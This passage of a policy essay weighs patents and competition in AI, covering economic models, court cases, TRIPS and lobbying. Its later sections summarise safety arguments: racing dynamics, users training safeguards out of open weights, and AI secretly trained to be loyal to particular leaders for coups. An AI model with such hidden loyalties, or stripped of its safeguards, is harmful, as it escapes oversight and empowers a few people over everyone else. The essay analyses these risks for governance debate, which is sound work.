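Bessen and Maskin's model supports patents when there is a single invention. Without patents, imitation leaves the inventor with only part of the invention's value, so some worthwhile research never happens. Patents solve this, and they also push would-be imitators to do their own research, which is useful because two companies with different approaches are more likely to succeed than one. Patents can cause too much research, since each company ignores the fact that it is reducing the other's chance of winning the patent. In the model, they still do more good than harm, provided that very valuable inventions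 are not too rare.

When each invention builds on the last, a patent on one can block the next. Bessen and Maskin argue that licensing may not solve this problem. The usual view is that the owner will license anyone with a promising idea in return for a share of the profit, but the owner does not know what the research will cost the other company and may therefore ask for too much.

Suppose the next advance is worth 100, including the later advances it makes possible. The patent owner working alone has a 50% chance of finding it, and the owner and a rival together have a 75% chance. The rival's research usually costs next to nothing, but one time in ten it costs 10. Even then the research is worth doing, because an extra 25% chance of gaining 100 is worth 25. Only the rival knows when its research is expensive, so the owner would have to lower its licence fee by 10 every time to be sure that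 the rival always accepts. This would gain the owner only 2.5 on average, because the lower fee adds research worth 25 just one time in ten. The owner therefore keeps the fee high, and the rival does no research in the expensive cases.

Without a patent, the rival needs no permission. If competition leaves each company with 45 of the 100, the rival's research adds 11.25 to its expected income, enough to cover the cost of 10. This result depends heavily on the numbers. If each company were left with only 30, the research would add only 7.5, and the rival would rather wait and copy. If the rival's research were nearly always expensive, the patent owner would choose the lower fee and patents would do better.

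Bessen and Maskin also show that inventors can gain from being copied if competition does not reduce their income too much, because the copier may find the next advance and the original inventor can then build on it. They mention Apple's 1981 advertisements welcoming IBM to the personal computer market. These are weak evidence of what Apple wanted, but the argument does not depend on them.

AI is a good example of innovation as a series, in which each invention builds on the last. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. Bessen and Maskin also assume that copying takes time or that few companies can do it, since otherwise imitators would drive the inventor's income to zero. The cost of training a frontier model limits the number of imitators, but distillation makes copying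 cheaper. Bessen and Maskin would keep patents that stop close copies but are narrow enough to leave room for rivals who add something of their own.

### How weak patent systems become strong ones

Boldrin and Levine accept that a well-designed patent system could encourage invention, but they want to abolish patents because they do not believe a government can keep the system well designed. Their 2012 draft applies Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, arguing that patent owners do most of the lobbying and consumers do very little. The patent office also deals mainly with applicants and their lawyers, who want it to approve more patents. Boldrin and Levine quote a director of the US office who reported that the approval rate had risen from 41.3% to 45.6% and concluded that the office was "on the right path".

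They see the same bias in the courts. In 1982, after lobbying by patent lawyers, Congress sent patent appeals to a specialised court, and some of those lawyers became its judges. In a 1994 decision that expanded software patents, three of the six judges in favour had been patent attorneys, and neither of the two against had been. Eight judges are too few to prove much, and the cost of litigation is a stronger argument. A company that defeats a bad patent in court pays the whole legal bill, while all its competitors benefit, so too few companies challenge bad patents.

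According to Third Bit's *The Invention of Intellectual Property* (2026), drug companies have had great influence over patent law worldwide. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 intellectual property agreement, high-income countries required the other members to match their patent standards.

Boldrin and Levine think companies become more interested in patents as their industry ages. A young industry grows fast and has many entrants, and its companies all gain from copying each other's improvements. Once growth slows and a few companies dominate, those companies use patents to keep newcomers out. Microsoft is their example. In 1991 Bill Gates warned that a start-up without patents would have to pay "whatever price the giants choose to impose". Twenty years later, Microsoft was collecting fees from makers of Android phones, and in its case against Motorola it relied on a patent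 for scheduling meetings.

If they are right, the fact that AI developers are not fighting over patents today is weak evidence that they won't later. A patent filed now could still be in force when its owner is growing slowly and looking for other income.

But they also claim that the politics of patents can only lead to ever stronger protection, and events in 2014 count against this. In *Alice v. CLS Bank*, the US Supreme Court considered a patent on using a computer as a trusted middleman in financial trades. The computer opened an account for each party, checked the balances in the morning, adjusted them during the day and settled the trades at the end of it. In a brief to the court, Google (2014), Amazon, Facebook and eight other organizations argued that this was an old financial practice with a computer added. They called abstract software patents "a plague on computer-related industries".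 In their view, the hard work is developing a specific application, and an abstract patent lets its owner block the people who do that work. They also wanted judges to reject such patents at the start of a lawsuit, before the costs mounted.

The court ruled unanimously against Alice that June. Some of the largest technology companies had asked for weaker patents and had won.

Boldrin and Levine could reply that the companies were protecting themselves. Google had recently bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility, mainly for patents it could use to countersue Apple and Microsoft. *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (Schultz, 2015), the published version of another brief in the case, describes companies building up such "defensive stockpiles" as software lawsuits increased. The reply is fair, but it means established companies will support weaker patents whenever they expect to be sued more often than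 they sue, so lobbying can push the law in either direction.

The Software Freedom Law Center's *Amicus Curiae* (2014) put Stallman's Free Software Foundation on the same side as Google, but Stallman wants much more than Google did. Google and its co-signers owned patents and said they supported a "high-quality patent system". Stallman thinks good patents are more dangerous than bad ones because they are harder to defeat. If half of the 100,000 patents he describes disappeared, he writes, it would still be "the same disaster".

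### Whether private companies should hold AI patents

Alexander Hartley, a doctoral student in comparative literature at Harvard, approached the subject from the left in *To Whom Does the World Belong?* (*Boston Review*, December 2024). He expects the patents, films and other property that AI produces to be worth far more than AI services themselves, and asks, "should we allow private companies to hold patents on this technology at all?" Tanglao (2024) quotes the passage in *ML should belong to governments like nuclear fission and fusion* and, as the title suggests, would answer no.

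Hartley discusses a comparison that Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, draws between nationalised AI and the US Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946. The commission owned the nuclear material and had authority over its use, while private companies did much of the work. Hartley acknowledges that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton fears what leaders such as Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping would do with nationalised AI. Hartley says government control of atomic weapons has been terribly dangerous, but he doubts that anyone would feel safer if corporations had owned the bomb.

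The history gives Hartley some support. The 1946 law that created the commission also banned patents on atomic weapons, and the United States still has such a ban. But the commission's power came mostly from controlling uranium and plutonium. The closest equivalents in AI are chips and model weights, and a ban on private patents would not change who controls them. Hartley writes that intellectual property law "builds the wall and locks the gate" around corporate AI, but companies protect their model weights mainly by keeping them secret.

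A ban would let everyone use the methods, including the largest companies. Andreessen could welcome that as an open market, and a supporter of nationalisation could see it as a first step towards public ownership. People who want opposite things for AI could therefore give the same answer to Hartley's question.

### Ways to limit patents

The WTO's TRIPS agreement restricts how member governments can limit AI patents. Members must offer patents in all fields of technology, may not discriminate between fields, and must let patents last at least 20 years from filing. A ban on AI patents would invite a complaint from another member. The agreement leaves some room for exceptions. In 2000 a WTO panel, ruling on Canadian drug patents, accepted that a government may make a genuine exception for a problem that arises only with certain products. European countries also exclude computer programs "as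 such", because they do not consider a program alone to be a technical invention.

Abolishing patents, as Boldrin and Levine prefer, would free an AI developer from licence fees and patent lawsuits. The developer would then have to rely on secrecy, contracts and its head start. Boldrin and Levine think a head start is usually enough, citing the more than 5 million iPhones Apple sold in the 16 months between the phone's launch and the first serious Android rival. But Apple had patents during that time, and ChatGPT faced chatbots from Google and Anthropic within four months of its launch.

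Developers might also keep more secrets if they could not get patents. Boldrin and Levine answer that a company patents only what it expects to leak before the patent runs out, so patents reveal little that would have stayed hidden. But patents can still make a method public sooner. One that would have leaked after ten years is typically published 18 months after the company files for a patent, and other researchers can learn from it before they are allowed to use it. The main drawback of abolishing all patents is in medicine, where even Boldrin and Levine accept that patents do a lot to encourage research. A country that abolished patents would also breach TRIPS.

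A more modest step is to narrow what is patent-eligible, as Google and its co-signers wanted. AI developers would then face less risk from patents on familiar tasks done "with a language model". Patents on specific training methods would survive. According to Stallman, the main drawback is that lawyers learn to rewrite the same claim in whatever form the new rule allows. He also objects that new rules for granting patents leave existing patents in force for up to 20 years. That is true of a law that covers only new applications, but a court ruling like the one in *Alice* can invalidate existing patents too.

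Stallman would leave the patents in place but limit what their owners can do with them. He proposes that developing, distributing or running a program on "generally used computing hardware" should not count as patent infringement, and cites a US law that shields surgeons from lawsuits over patented procedures. Patent owners could not avoid the rule by rewording their claims, and it would apply to existing patents immediately. The rule would be harder to apply to AI because some of the hardware is specialised. An ordinary server would surely qualify, but Google trains models on chips it designed for the purpose, and courts would have to decide whether a data centre full of them is generally used hardware. A broad reading would protect nearly all of AI from infringement claims and bring back the TRIPS problem.

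Boldrin and Levine propose shorter patent terms as a fallback. With a five-year term, a patent filed when ChatGPT came out would expire in November 2027 instead of 2042. Developers would be free to use old methods sooner, though five years is still several generations of models. TRIPS rules out such a short term, but a government could raise patent renewal fees so that more owners let weak patents lapse. Higher fees would be harder on a start-up than on a large company such as Google.

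A defence for independent inventors would let a developer keep using a patented method that its own engineers had worked out themselves. At present, as Stallman complains, proof of this is "entirely irrelevant". The defence suits AI well because many teams work on the same problems and often reach similar answers. The patent owner could still stop people who copied the method. The lawyer Stephen Maurer and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer argued in 2002 that such a defence would also lower licence fees, since an owner who charged too much would drive others to invent the method for themselves. The main drawback is that AI researchers read the same papers and move between companies, so it would be hard to prove that nobody on a team had learned of the method from its owner. The defence would also give developers another reason not to read patents, which many already avoid because knowing about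 a patent can triple the damages for infringing it.

Under a compulsory licence, the state allows a developer to use a patent without the owner's consent, usually for a fee, so the owner could not use the patent to shut a rival out of a field. Leaderman (2019) finds lasting exceptions to patent owners' exclusive rights in US environmental, energy and pesticide rules. *The CRISPR Revolution* suggests moving somewhat towards compulsory licences in light of the experience with gene editing.

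In the stacking example, if the state set each of the four fees at 5 instead of 20, the price would fall from 80 to 20, sales would rise from 20 to 80, and the owners would still earn 1,600 between them. But a real official would not know the demand for an AI service, and fees that were too low would discourage research. TRIPS also generally requires a government to consider each licence separately and to pay the owner adequately, which would be slow when a product needs hundreds of patents.

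Prizes and public research funding pay for inventions without giving anyone the right to exclude others. AI developers could use the results freely and would compete on how well they applied them. The ARC Prize, a contest in AI reasoning that began in 2024, pays only entrants who make their solutions public. Social Europe's *Outsourcing Our Future to For-Profit AI* adds that taxpayers already fund much of the science that companies later patent or hide. The drawback is that somebody has to choose what to fund. Prize organisers must be able to describe the goal in advance, and in 2016 nobody could have described the transformer. Research grants are more flexible, but they let officials decide which ideas receive money, the kind of power Catalini does not want them to have.

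## The case for patents as a reward for research

Under a patent system, unlike with a prize or a grant, the inventor chooses the project and bears the risk, and customers decide afterwards what the result is worth to them. Defenders of patents therefore see them as a way to make a market work where it would otherwise work badly.

### Costly to find, cheap to copy

The economic problem behind the patent bargain is that information is "expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce" (Nordhaus, 1967, *The Optimal Life of a Patent*).

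Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why a free market does too little research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure an inventor against failure, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. Only a large corporation can spread the risk over many projects. Inventors also capture only part of the value of what they find. If one inventor shows that a certain metal resists heat, a rival who then tests related metals is using the discovery without paying for it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, since its main use is in other people's research.

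Ideas are also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge an idea without hearing it, and after hearing it has no need to pay. Suppose two researchers offer a large AI developer a cheaper way to train models. The developer's engineers will ask how it works. If the researchers have a patent on the method, they can explain it, because the developer would still need a licence to use it.

Arrow wanted governments and other nonprofit bodies to pay for research. He did not think patents solved the problem, because patent law would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to pay inventors for everything others gain from their work. Charging for an invention also means that fewer people use it, though sharing it would cost almost nothing. Patent defenders who rely on Arrow must therefore also argue that officials would choose projects badly. Arrow took this worry seriously, and cited a colleague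 who thought that governments avoided risky research and made too many decisions centrally.

### How long the reward should last

Nordhaus asked how long a patent should last, and developed his answer in a 1969 book. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) simplify it in *Patents and Research Investments*. A company takes on a project if the chance of success, multiplied by the years of monopoly and the profit per year, is at least as large as the cost. The monopoly ends when the patent expires or the invention becomes obsolete, whichever comes first. A longer patent term leads to some inventions that would not otherwise exist, but it also keeps prices high for longer on all the inventions that would have been made under a shorter term.

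In an imaginary case that ignores interest, ten possible inventions would each be useful for 20 years and worth 20 a year to society if anyone could use them. While a patent lasts, its owner earns 10 a year, customers gain 5, and the remaining 5 is lost because the high price puts some people off. Nine of the inventions cost 40 each to develop, and the tenth costs 100.

A four-year patent covers the cost of the nine cheap inventions, and a ten-year patent covers the cost of all ten. The longer patent gives society the tenth invention, which is worth 250 after its costs, but it also adds six years of high prices to the other nine, which loses 270. The four-year patent is therefore slightly better. With eight cheap inventions instead of nine, the loss would be 240 and the ten-year patent would be better.

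The best term therefore depends on how many inventions would exist without patents, which probably varies between industries. Budish and colleagues suggest, for example, that software might deserve shorter patents than drugs if more of it would be written without them. They also report that after nearly half a century of work, economists had "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how much research an extra year of protection brings. The model supports some reward, but without that evidence it cannot justify 20 years or any other specific term. It also leaves out the effect of patents on later inventions, which is central to Bessen and Maskin's argument.

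### The lead an AI developer needs

Patents are only one way for an inventor to stay ahead of imitators. Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, points out that Nordhaus, in his theory of patents, almost ignored the advantage of being first. How much AI needs patents depends largely on how long that advantage lasts.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on research that leads to a better model. The model earns $400 million a year until rivals copy it, and then competition removes the profit. The developer discounts future earnings at 10% a year because money that arrives later is worth less. A lead of *T* years is then worth 4,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1*T*)) million dollars at launch.

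| Length of lead | Value of earnings ($ million) | Gain or loss after research costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 195 | −305 |
| 16 months | 500 | 0 |
| 2 years | 725 | +225 |
| 5 years | 1,574 | +1,074 |
| 20 years | 3,459 | +2,959 |

The research pays for itself only if the lead lasts at least about 16 months. A developer that expects rivals to catch up in six months would not start the research, even though customers might value the model at far more than it cost. A 20-year lead would earn the developer nearly seven times its costs, so this example does not justify such a long patent.

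If only one project in four succeeds, each success has to earn $2 billion to cover the failures as well, and the lead has to last almost seven years. Patents matter more for research that is likely to fail than for improvements that a competent team can be fairly sure of making.

Several features of AI lengthen a developer's lead over its rivals. Secrecy is one, and the National Law Review's *"Delete All IP law"?* (2025) calls model weights and proprietary training data "nearly impossible to reverse engineer". Computing power is another, because a rival that learns exactly how a model works may still have to wait for the chips to train its own. Scale also helps, since a developer with many customers can spread the cost of research over more sales than a newcomer can.

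Other features of AI development shorten a developer's lead over its rivals. Researchers publish papers, and competitors can learn from a good result which direction to try, even when the details are missing. Arrow noticed in 1962 that employees carry knowledge from one firm to another, and California, where several of the leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Distillation may also give a rival much of the benefit of a method without the rival having to learn it.

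A patent would help against only some of these. If an engineer left for a competitor, the competitor still could not lawfully use a patented training method. But a rival that copies by distillation may never perform the patented steps, because it trains its own model on the finished model's answers.

A further difficulty is that US patents typically take two or three years to grant, and until then the owner cannot get a court to stop others from using the method. Suppose the developer in the example applies at launch, rivals copy the model after six months, and the developer stops them when the patent is granted two and a half years after launch. To recover its costs, the developer needs the method to keep earning $400 million a year until about three and a half years after launch. Few models stay on sale that long, though a training method can remain in use after the model that first used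 it is withdrawn. An applicant can shorten the wait by filing before launch and by paying the US patent office for faster examination.

### Small inventors and companies with scale

Arrow also asked who gains more from an invention that lowers costs, a monopolist or an outsider who sells it to a competitive industry. Patent defenders could use this comparison more than they do. Suppose demand is the same as in the earlier licence-fee example, with customers buying 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from 60 to 40.

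A monopolist would raise its profit from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. In a competitive industry that sells at 60, an outside inventor could charge a royalty of 20 on each of the 40 units sold and earn 800. The monopolist gains less because it was already making money with the old method. Arrow concluded that competition gives a stronger incentive to invent, provided the inventor can collect the royalty. The case for patents is that they let the inventor collect it. In his model, the stronger incentive requires both competition and the inventor's right to charge, whereas the fourth premise of the argument for limiting AI patents treats the two as opposed.

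Much of the recent argument about small inventors began in April 2025, when Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, posted a call to delete all intellectual property law and Elon Musk agreed. IPWatchdog's *Who Wants Weak IP Laws?*, an economic analysis published that month, argues that some companies would give up the legal power to exclude competitors because they can already exclude them by other means. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, and a large producer has lower costs per customer. A newcomer with a better product has neither advantage, and the large company can copy the product and sell it to its existing customers. A patent is one of the few things that could prevent this. The article quotes Musk's remark that "Patents are for the weak" and treats it as a good reason to keep them.

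A start-up might, for example, find a way to run language models at half the usual cost. If it has no patent, the largest developers can adopt the method within weeks, and the start-up has paid for research that helps its competitors most. A patent lets it license the method to all of them, sell itself to one, or use the cost advantage to win customers. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes the licensing option in a January 2025 article for Truth on the Market. He argues that patents create a "market for inventions", in which people who are good at research can sell their results to people who are good at manufacturing or marketing.

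Abbott wants fewer rules for AI developers as well as stronger patents, so he agrees with much of what Catalini and Andreessen say about regulation. He also cites several forecasts that AI will greatly increase economic growth, but these do not show that stronger patents would lead to more AI.

Patents can also help a company be more open. Fortune's *Why America's Patent System Is Not Killing Innovation* (2015) describes ManyWorlds, a small machine learning company with 30 patents. ManyWorlds let customers and outside developers connect to its software and adapt it. According to the article, without patents competitors could have taken the company's inventions, and it might have had to restrict access.

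The National Law Review article concedes that the providers of large language models do not depend on patents for their dominance, because they have secrets and a head start. If so, patents can hardly be paying for frontier research, and the reward argument is strongest for smaller companies that sell tools, chips or applications. Patents also do only so much for a newcomer, because a start-up with an excellent patent still has no data centre and may end up selling the patent to the company it hoped to challenge. That sale would reward the founders without making the market less concentrated.

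### The cost of enforcing a patent

A patent costs millions of dollars to enforce, so it is worth more to people who have that much money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and two other organizations told the US Senate in *Strong Opposition to the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA)* (2026) that defending against even a meritless patent suit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. They expect broader patents to burden start-ups and open-source projects most, because large corporations have their own patents and legal budgets.

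They were writing about companies that get sued, but a small company that wants to sue has a similar problem. If it sells a product, a large defendant can search its thousands of patents for one that the product infringes, and countersue. Some lawyers will take a good case for a share of the winnings. An inventor can also sell the patent to a patent assertion entity, which doesn't have to fear a countersuit. The sale pays the inventor, but it also supplies patents to the firms that other start-ups complain about.

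Some small inventors say that the patent system already fails them. Paul Morinville gave evidence to Congress for US Inventor, a campaign group with 13,000 supporters. In *The United States patent system has failed. China is rising*, he called patents "useless" to inventors and to the start-ups that depend on them, and blamed 15 years of mistaken reforms. Although he wanted stronger patent rights, his complaint weighs against the claim that patents protect the weak today.

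Abbott proposes making injunctions easier to obtain. Before 2006, a US patent owner who proved infringement could usually expect the court to stop it. That year the Supreme Court ended the presumption in favor of injunctions, so some owners now receive only money. A large company may treat those payments as an ordinary cost of copying. A credible threat of an injunction would give start-ups more bargaining power, but it would do the same for patent assertion entities. NTP obtained its settlement from BlackBerry's maker two months before the Supreme Court's ruling, when the threat of a shutdown was still at its strongest. Courts could distinguish start-ups from assertion entities by asking whether the owner sells a competing product, though this would leave out inventors who only license their patents.

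### Publication or secrecy

The other argument that patents help competition is that without them companies would rely on secrecy. Andrei Iancu, who directed the US patent office under President Trump from 2018 to 2021, told senators in *Questions for the Record* (2026) that unreliable patents would make AI innovation "go dark and consolidate". He said companies would keep their training methods and model designs secret, and that "a trade secret teaches no one and can last forever".

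He thinks secrecy also favours large companies, which can afford more security and can guard their know-how for as long as they like. A start-up has trouble doing the same, and it cannot easily show a secret to investors, for the reason Arrow gave. On this view, weakening patents to disperse power would leave more of the knowledge with the largest companies.

This is partly right, since a secret need not expire. But unlike a patent, a secret does not stop others from using an invention they develop independently, and it may not last long in a field where many teams work on the same problems.

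Patents may also disclose less than Iancu suggests. Software patents often describe a program by what each part does, and US courts have generally accepted this. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), the appeals court for patent cases held that an applicant normally need not supply the code, because a skilled programmer can write it once the functions are known. US law also requires inventors to describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 a defendant has not been able to defeat a patent by showing that the inventor left this out.

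The imaginary patent on a rising threshold would describe discarding more of the model's answers as training proceeds. It might omit which schedule worked best, which questions the company used and how the company noticed when the scoring model was wrong. A competent team could get the method working from the patent, perhaps after months of expensive trials, but the owner would keep the knowledge that made it work well.

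Infringement inside a closed model is hard to detect, which is an even greater obstacle to disclosure. Suppose the developer in the lead-time example could keep its method secret for two years, which would be worth $725 million. If it applied for a patent at launch, rivals could usually read the application after 18 months, by which time the developer would have earned $557 million. Anything it earned after that would depend on catching rivals who use the method. Many developers would choose secrecy even if every valid patent were certain to survive in court. Stronger patents are more likely to encourage disclosure of inventions that are visible in a finished product, such as a chip design or a medical device.

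OpenAI's behaviour fits this. Its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's design, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that the United States granted 48,197 AI patents that year. So AI patents were being granted in large numbers, and a leading developer still kept its most valuable methods secret.

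AI may also be making disclosure riskier for inventors. Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, discusses "super-fast followers", drug-industry competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and pursue related drugs and patents of their own. The patent bargain then works unusually well for the public, because others build on the published knowledge sooner, but inventors give away more by publishing than they used to. They therefore have another reason to keep their inventions secret or to ask for broader claims.

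### Patents and competition between countries

Some supporters of strong patents are more worried about China than about large companies. The NSCAI (2021), a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security, warned that American courts had narrowed what inventors could patent while China was strengthening its own system. It feared that China would "fill the void".

Rama Elluru, a former patent judge, advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness. In IPWatchdog Unleashed's *Is America's Patent System Ready for the AI Arms Race?*, she argues that policymakers seldom connect patents with strategic competition, although China already treats intellectual property as a source of national power. She reasons that patents encourage invention, which strengthens the economy and so supports national security.

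The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP) made a similar case to the Senate in July 2026, in support of a bill that would make more kinds of inventions eligible for patents. C4IP (2026) wrote that Europe, China, Japan and South Korea all allow patents on a wider range of inventions than the United States does. It also cited an Australian study in which China leads in 66 of 74 important technologies. The study ranks countries by their share of highly cited research papers, so it is good evidence that Chinese science is strong, but it does little to show that patent law is the reason.

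David Kappos, who ran the patent office under President Obama, co-chairs C4IP with Iancu. In *America's Technology-Neutral Patent System Is a Competitive Advantage*, Kappos (2026) argues that patent rights should not depend on the kind of technology. He was responding to bills about drug patents, but the principle would also rule out special limits on AI patents.

Nordhaus's model suggests that patent terms should differ between industries, since the best term depends on how much research would happen anyway. But uniform rules have practical advantages. If each industry had its own rules, each would lobby for better ones, and applicants would dispute which industry they belonged to. The Stanford researchers found that the US government's method for identifying AI patents caught fewer than four in ten of them, which suggests that a special rule for AI would be hard to apply.

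Several of these advocates have professional ties to patent owners. Kappos joined the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore after leaving the patent office, and Iancu is a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, though he says his views are his own. Legis1, which tracks Congress, reports that C4IP has filed lobbying disclosures covering the eligibility bill. The Innovation Alliance, which made the same argument about China after the Senate hearing, is a coalition of companies that own patents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposes the bill, also has an interest in the outcome, because patent owners often sue members such as Google and Amazon.

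Lee (2026), the association's head of intellectual property policy, gives the best reply to the argument about China in *Responses to Questions for the Record from Chairman Grassley*. Lee points out that foreign owners receive most US patents each year. Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, received nearly 3,500 in 2025, the fourth-largest number. A US patent also applies only to what happens in the United States. A factory in Ohio that uses a patented process can be liable for everything it makes, including exports, while a factory in Shenzhen is free to make the same goods for other markets.

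This can expose American companies to lawsuits. *Securing Patent Law* (2023) describes a dispute in which Xiaomi, one of China's largest electronics companies, owned the patent and a start-up in Washington State was accused of infringing it.

The territorial limit of patents also weakens the claim that narrow US patents drive research abroad. An inventor in California can already patent in China, and moving a laboratory to Shanghai would not improve the inventor's US protection. The claim is stronger for start-ups, which often sell only at home at first and may be unable to afford patents in several countries.

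Patent counts are a poor guide to who is ahead. In 2023 China granted nearly four times as many AI patents as the United States, yet the Stanford researchers concluded that China learned more from American inventions than the United States learned from Chinese ones. Lee adds that American companies received 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, about 15 times as much as Chinese companies. These figures make it hard to argue that patent law has seriously harmed American AI, but they do not show that narrower patents helped, because the United States also has deep capital markets and most of the leading developers.

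Even if stronger patents helped the United States stay ahead of China, they might do nothing to disperse power within the United States. The national-competition argument concerns which country leads, and the United States would still lead if only two American companies were ahead.

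## The case for few developers under public control

Some people could accept an AI industry with only two or three leading companies if someone supervised those companies. Many of these people think dangerous capabilities are safer when few companies have them. Others dislike the concentration but doubt that competition will end it, and would regulate the leading companies much as the United States once regulated railways and telephone networks.

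### Why a close race is dangerous

In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the safety argument against openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He expected it to do good in the short run, since more people could use the results and nobody would have to deal with patent thickets. He also did not think it would end private research, because companies do research partly to keep up with the field, and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

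Bostrom worried about the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Bostrom argues that the leader in a close race can't pause without losing its place. Suppose the safety controls can only be finished once the AI itself works, and take another six months. A developer with a year's lead could wait for them, but a developer with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival pass. For the same reason, the leader in a close race can't accept a safe version of its AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

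The number of competitors also matters. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no catastrophe. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of its only rival in capability, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a catastrophe. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with anything below 0.2, and would prefer that risk to losing. To be sure the rival can't overtake it, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most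 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of catastrophe. A lead of 0.6 would cut the risk to 40%.

The risk would also fall to 40% if the lead stayed at 0.3 but each developer thought a safe victory by the other was half as good as its own. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* measures how much the developers mind losing, from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Nobody knows the real values, but the model implies that governments can make a race safer by widening the lead or by making developers mind losing less.

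Secrecy has not given today's leaders much of a lead. They publish far less than in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still closely matched. A government that wanted the slack Bostrom describes would probably have to reduce the number of developers or hold all of them to the same rules. Four companies quickly endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests that a small group can at least start to coordinate.

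Bostrom concedes that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Safety researchers were divided on this from the start. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, called the fear of concentrated power justified. Bostrom wanted developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, and to let outsiders supervise their plans.

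He was less persuaded that many rival AIs would keep one another in check. If developers copy the same design, their AIs may share the same flaw. He points out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them. And if some future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, each additional party able to make it adds to the danger.

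This argument gives little support to strong patents. A patent publishes the method, even to people who intend to misuse it, and restrains only those who obey the law, so someone who mainly fears misuse should prefer secrecy. A patent might widen a developer's lead over American rivals, but not over a rival in a country where the developer has no patent.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control over the copies people have downloaded, and a user with some technical skill can train the safeguards away. A release is hard to reverse, as Meta found when it tried and failed to remove unofficial copies of Llama.

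The best argument for staged access is that a developer can delay wider access if early testers find a problem, which it cannot do after publishing the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports one such plan. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and planned to release the model broadly while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

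Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks closed models are the greater danger. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes his view that people will soon get nearly everything they read through a few proprietary systems, and that this is worse than any imagined catastrophe from open-source AI. The two fears concern different capabilities, so a government could act on both. It could let developers publish the weights of ordinary models and restrict only those that testing shows can, for example, design pathogens. But restriction mostly delays the release of such capabilities, because other developers will eventually match the restricted model and some of them will publish their weights.

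### One national project

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A single project would end the race between American companies. It could also guard its weights with military security, and Congress would have one organisation to oversee instead of several.

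*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, accepts much of the case for few developers but rejects an American crash programme. They want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states. They expect that China would see such a programme as a bid for dominance and might sabotage the American data centres. In terms of the racing model, the programme would remove the domestic competitors but raise *e* for the foreign one.

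Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raise a domestic objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. The danger is greatest if a few people have exclusive access to the best models, or can secretly train them to be loyal to particular leaders. A single project would make those conditions more likely, whether a company or a president ran it.

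They object to unchecked control, which some forms of public control might avoid. A legislature could fund a project while giving courts, opposition parties and outside auditors their own access to its models. It is much harder to say whether those checks would hold in an emergency, which is when governments usually start crash programmes.

### Regulating AI like a railway

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, worry less about catastrophe than about the ordinary power of companies that others can't avoid dealing with. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nearly all applications depend on a few suppliers of the other three, even though new applications appear every day and make that part of the industry look competitive. When the professors wrote, a person who asked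 ChatGPT for a joke was using an OpenAI model on Microsoft's computers, which ran on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

Supporters of public control prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits, because markets can change before a lawsuit ends. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before ChatGPT came out, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025, when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

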